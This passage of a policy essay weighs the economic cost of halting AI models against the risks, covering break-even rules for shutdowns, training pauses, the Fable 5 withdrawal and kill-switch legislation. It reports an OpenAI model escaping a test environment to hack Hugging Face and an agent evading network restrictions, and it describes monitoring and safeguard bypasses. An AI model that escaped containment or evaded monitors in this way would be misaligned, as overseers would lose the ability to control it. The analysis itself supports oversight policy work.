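If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Increasing code by 180%, to 2.8, raises output only to 1.24, so losing AI would reduce output by about 19%. But if the firm has since dismissed programmers, and those who remain can write only half as much code without AI as the old team did, output would fall to 0.61. That is about 51% below its level with AI and well below where it started. The weights are arbitrary, but the example shows how removing AI can greatly reduce output even if adding it raised output only a little.

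Even time savings can overstate the loss. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of workers, the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, or practically zero. People may have spent the time on better work or longer breaks. If so, losing AI would leave them worse off but wouldn't necessarily reduce their output. The data are self-reported, and people are probably bad at judging their own output.

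### What AI adds to GDP and to people's lives

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had little effect on overall productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. The economist Daron Acemoglu had earlier forecast a gain of less than 0.66% over ten years. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, explains that he limited the gain by the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI can do. That share has grown with newer models, so his forecast now looks much too low. His method also works best for small changes, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if AI suddenly became unavailable.

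GDP misses most of the value of free chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore asked users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen payment of $1 to $500. The average user would want $124.50 and the median user about $11, so a small group accounts for most of the value. Across 115 million users, the average implies a total of $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

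Dividing $183 billion by 52 gives $3.5 billion for a week without AI, but this probably overstates the loss from a short halt, because people can wait for it to end. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate for a full year may be too low. As with willingness to pay for a phone, adding the estimate to lost GDP would count some income twice, because nearly half of the people surveyed use AI for work.

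In the survey, people who used several AI tools did not value them significantly more than people who used one, which suggests that the tools do much the same job for most users. If so, losing one tool would cost far less than losing them all.

### What changes the cost over time

A shutdown becomes more expensive as people come to depend on AI and lose the skills to work without it. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a worker's output in an outage as the worker's own skill times whatever help AI still provides, minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the severity of the outage and with how much thinking the worker has already handed over to AI. The model has no measured values, but it explains why the same outage could cost more in 2028 than in 2026.

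Losing staff may matter more than losing skills, because a firm can't rehire a whole department in a week. The cost rises further when firms let AI run processes unsupervised, since there may be no manual process to return to. Firms can limit the damage by keeping some trained people and practising without AI, but this costs money every year, and a firm whose AI rarely fails will be tempted to stop.

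Rival models lower the cost of a shutdown, since a firm that can send its requests to another provider may lose only minutes. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lower it further because their developers can't switch off existing copies. Firms with enough computing power could keep using these models even if all commercial services were halted.

But switching can be slow once a firm has built its products around a model. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that removing Chinese open-weight models from American companies would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty. Still, companies chose the models partly because they are easy to customise,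 and much of that customisation may not carry over to a replacement.

An estimate for withdrawing one model should therefore include the one-off cost of switching. If 10,000 firms each spent $200,000 on engineers and testing, the total would be $2 billion, more than five times the $380 million of output lost in a week in the earlier example. Firms might pay this even if the model came back after that week, because many would not want to depend on it again.

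## How dependence on AI affects willingness to shut it down

As an economy comes to rely on AI, halting it causes greater losses, but those losses deter some of the people who might order a halt more than others. A ruler who cuts the internet during protests may keep power as a result, while traders and patients bear most of the loss. An official who halts AI for safety imposes a loss that everyone can see, and if the halt prevents a disaster, nobody can be sure that the disaster would have happened.

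Growing dependence on AI could therefore make cautious governments reluctant to halt it while doing little to restrain abusive ones. Whether this happens depends on how close each government is to changing its mind about a shutdown.

### When a halt is worth its cost

A government that counts everyone's losses equally should order a halt if

probability of harm × loss averted > cost of halting

Suppose a halt costs $50 billion, about three and a half weeks without generative AI at the rate estimated earlier for the United States, and would prevent a $5 trillion loss. The halt breaks even if the probability of that loss is 1% ($50 billion divided by $5 trillion).

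The estimate should count only the damage that the halt would prevent. If attackers can do the same damage with a rival's model, withdrawing one model prevents almost none of it. If the halt has a one in five chance of preventing the disaster, the expected loss averted falls to $1 trillion and the break-even probability rises to 5%.

Warnings of disaster will often be wrong, which makes the probability of disaster hard to judge. Suppose that in any month there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model is about to cause the disaster. A warning system catches nine out of ten real dangers but also raises an alarm in 5% of safe months. Over 100,000 months, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so the chance of disaster after an alarm would be about 1.8%. That chance justifies a halt costing $50 billion but not one costing $100 billion.

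The table shows how often the system could raise false alarms before the government should stop acting on them.

| Cost of halting | Loss averted | Break-even probability | Highest acceptable false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $5tn | 0.4% | 22.4% |
| $50bn | $5tn | 1% | 8.9% |
| $100bn | $5tn | 2% | 4.4% |
| $250bn | $5tn | 5% | 1.7% |
| $100bn | $10tn | 1% | 8.9% |

Dependence on AI raises the cost of a halt, and doubling that cost roughly halves the false alarm rate that a government can accept. Dependence therefore also makes good warning systems more valuable.

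After a false alarm, people may ignore the next shutdown order. If that lost trust is valued at $25 billion, the break-even probability in the first example rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

Even an official who follows the rule perfectly will usually look wrong. If every halt had a 1% chance of averting a disaster, about 99 out of 100 would seem unnecessary. An official who expects blame for those halts may give averted losses, which nobody sees, only a tenth of their real weight, and would then wait until the chance of disaster reached 10% instead of 1%. If the cost of a halt doubled, that official would wait for 20%.

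### Does cost restrain caution more than abuse?

A higher cost discourages both cautious and abusive governments from ordering a halt, but it may have to rise much more to change an abusive government's decision. In the earlier example of a president facing protests, the national loss would have to rise 20-fold to prevent the internet shutdown, because the president bore so little of it. A cautious official with a 1.8% warning and a 1% threshold would no longer order a halt once the cost rose by about 80%.

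These numbers favour the argument, since an official who saw a 20% chance of disaster could also tolerate a 20-fold rise in cost. The argument therefore applies mainly to uncertain warnings, which are probably the most common kind because clear evidence of a disaster tends to arrive late. Cautious governments are also more likely to obey courts that ask whether an order is proportionate, so a high cost influences them more.

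One reply is that abusive governments will depend on AI too. If the police, the army and the tax office run on it, a general halt would hurt the ruler directly, much as losing phone service hurt the Taliban. But the ruler can exempt them from the halt, as Iran and Russia did with internet access.

Dependence can also increase the loss that a halt averts, because an AI system that runs payments or power grids can do more damage than one that drafts emails. In the table's last row, the cost and the averted loss have both doubled, so the threshold is back at 1%. Dependence increases the averted loss for accidents in systems that AI controls, but not for a biological weapon, which would kill as many people whether or not the economy depended on AI.

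The best reply to the argument about dependence is that a government can act before anyone depends on a model. Halting a training run doesn't disrupt hospitals or shops, so its cost need not rise as they come to rely on existing models. The argument is therefore much weaker for models still in training than for services already in wide use.

### Pauses that stopped only training

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*. On 7 August OpenAI decided that another model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it slowed Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its models over such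 a risk.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving an amount. Its new monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

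*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, describes an incident on 20 September that led OpenAI to pause again. An AI agent working on a search task got round its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, testing them and running them with tools. It said it would not restart the affected training run. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

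ChatGPT and the public service for software developers kept working throughout the September pause. The pauses therefore show that a company will stop work at its own expense, but they are weak evidence that it would switch off a product its customers rely on.

Even a pause in training sets an AI developer back against its competitors. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. An order to pause that applied to every American developer would remove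 this disadvantage among them, but not against foreign companies.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

A government has already forced a model out of public use. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

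Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic argued that one narrow way around the safeguards was not reason enough to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that if it were, developers could release hardly any new models.

The concern came from Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including a rival's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost no loss, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and officials may not have known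 about it on 12 June. But comparing a model with those already on sale is a quick check to make before ordering its withdrawal.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so some of the disruption to users continues.

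The withdrawal probably did little damage to other businesses. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that most had not built Fable 5 into their products within three days, and warns that a later suspension could do much more damage. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, expected the main harm to Anthropic to be a delay in listing its shares. It lowered its estimate of the chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so there was no delay on that scale.

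Other developers may have become more cautious. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The government acted when few businesses depended on the model, when a halt is easiest to justify under the break-even rule. No public evidence shows that officials chose the date for that reason. The government also explained so little that outsiders had no good way to tell whether the order was a sincere safety measure or pressure on a company it was already fighting.

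### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

That fight had become public in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute began after Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused to accept any restrictions and argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

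Courts have disagreed about the government's actions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one.

Anthropic warned investors of possible "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Agencies also have to replace Claude, and the cost depends on how many systems used it and how much it costs to rebuild and test each one. As an illustration, replacing 500 systems at $200,000 each would cost $100 million. Systems that handle secret information would probably cost more because a replacement needs security approval.

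The designation did not affect most of the people who depend on Claude, because private customers outside government work could keep using it. An order against one developer costs the rest of the economy little as long as rivals sell something similar, so dependence on AI as a whole does little to protect a single company from a government that wants to punish it.

### Who should be able to order a halt

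In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely if they slow down enough.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the proposed powers, which would let the government block a model's release or an internal training run, through a defined process, when the model's abilities outgrew its safeguards. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train. Officials could act before the public depends on a model, but they would have to judge the danger without any record of the model in use, which makes false alarms more likely.

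An earlier Anthropic draft bill was narrower. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reports that it would let the government block only models capable of causing at least $1 billion in damage, or about 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. A federal judge would decide. The threshold covers only the size of the damage, so to apply the break-even rule the judge would still have to weigh its probability and the cost of a halt. A 1% chance of a $1 billion loss justifies a halt costing up to $10 million, while the same chance of a $5 trillion loss justifies one costing up to $50 billion.

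David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The charge has some merit, because large developers can afford audits and lawyers more easily than small ones. Anthropic's draft bill would also have barred other agencies from suspending a model, which would have protected the company from a repeat of June. But the proposed powers apply to the most advanced models, so Anthropic's own training runs would be among the first that officials could stop. The charge is fairer if the thresholds also cover small competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

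OpenAI's leaders have called for shared limits on AI's capabilities, but Parekh notes that they propose no role for government and no enforcement. A draft Senate bill would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas.

The European Commission has been able to restrict general-purpose models' access to the EU market since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). An order restricting a model would stop Europeans from using it, but the model could keep running elsewhere. The order would therefore do little against a cyberattack launched from another continent, though the threat of losing European customers might persuade the developer to fix the problem. Many leading developers are American or Chinese,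 so much of the lost revenue would fall outside the EU, which makes an order cheaper for the EU whether or not it is justified.

Public opinion on shutting down AI is hard to judge. Governors who campaigned on tougher rules for data centres won in November from Texas to Georgia, according to Parekh, but voters can oppose a data centre and still want their chatbot. Surveys on whether AI should slow down have a similar weakness unless they specify what people would lose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide better evidence because their survey put a price on giving up AI. A small group of users accounted for most of the value, so most people might tolerate a halt while a minority with a lot to lose would fight it. But the researchers asked people about giving up AI while everyone else kept it, and did not mention any danger.

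### Keeping a halt affordable

**Narrow orders** reduce the cost only if companies can carry them out. The June order applied to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access to the models too. Forrester notes that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to verify citizenship. Citizenship checks would let any later government cut people off by nationality, so a safer narrow order would restrict a dangerous function instead of a group of people. The filter that ended the Fable 5 dispute restricted a function, although Anthropic took more than two weeks to build it and satisfy the government.

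**Rehearsed fallbacks** let firms switch quickly. Forrester recommends software that can send work to several providers, replacement models that firms test in advance, and a list of every process tied to one model. If this reduced the cost of a halt from $50 billion to $20 billion, the break-even probability would fall from 1% to 0.4%. A fallback that uses another commercial model won't help if the government halts all commercial models. Fallbacks also make it easier to punish one developer, because its customers have less reason to complain, but they make those customers harder to pressure.

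**Keeping hospitals and payments running** would prevent some of the worst harm from a shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require officials writing the rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Moving them is better than exempting a hospital from the halt, which would leave it running the model that officials think is dangerous. But officials can use a list of protected users to favour their allies, as Russia did when it included a pro-Kremlin broadcaster on its whitelist. They would have less room to do this if the law set the categories before any emergency and covered every hospital and payment firm.

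**Expiry dates** can lower the threshold more than any of these, if officials use the time to investigate. Suppose the first three days of a halt cost $2 billion and inspectors can find out in that time whether the alarm is real. The government continues, for another $48 billion, only if it is. It pays the $2 billion for every alarm but the $48 billion only for real ones, so the break-even probability is

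2/(5,000 − 48) = 0.04%

This is a twenty-fifth of the original 1%. It assumes that the inspectors are always right and always finish on time, which is optimistic given that the Fable 5 dispute took 19 days. OpenAI instead checks first, and its staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

A short order is also enough for an abusive government to take AI tools offline during a week of protests, and it can issue another when the first expires. Each renewal should therefore require new evidence and a judge's approval. The AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after an incident such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay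 in force, and if the secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, want humans to "remain the ones who can say stop", but The Next Web points out that the person with that power would be a Trump administration official.

The bill's penalties may also be too low. A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in more than $20 million a day from it, so it could lose less money by paying the fine than by obeying the order, although the government could also ask a court to intervene.

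The bill doesn't provide compensation, which would move the cost of a halt from businesses to whoever pays them. If the treasury pays, an unjustified order becomes more expensive for the government, so compensation can discourage abuse in a way the other measures don't. It can also discourage a cautious government with a tight budget from ordering a halt. A fund paid for by AI developers would avoid that problem, but an abusive government would then be spending the developers' money instead of its own. One compromise is for the fund to compensate customers after a reasonable false alarm, and for the treasury to pay if a court finds that the order had no reasonable basis. This would still restrain only governments that obey their courts.
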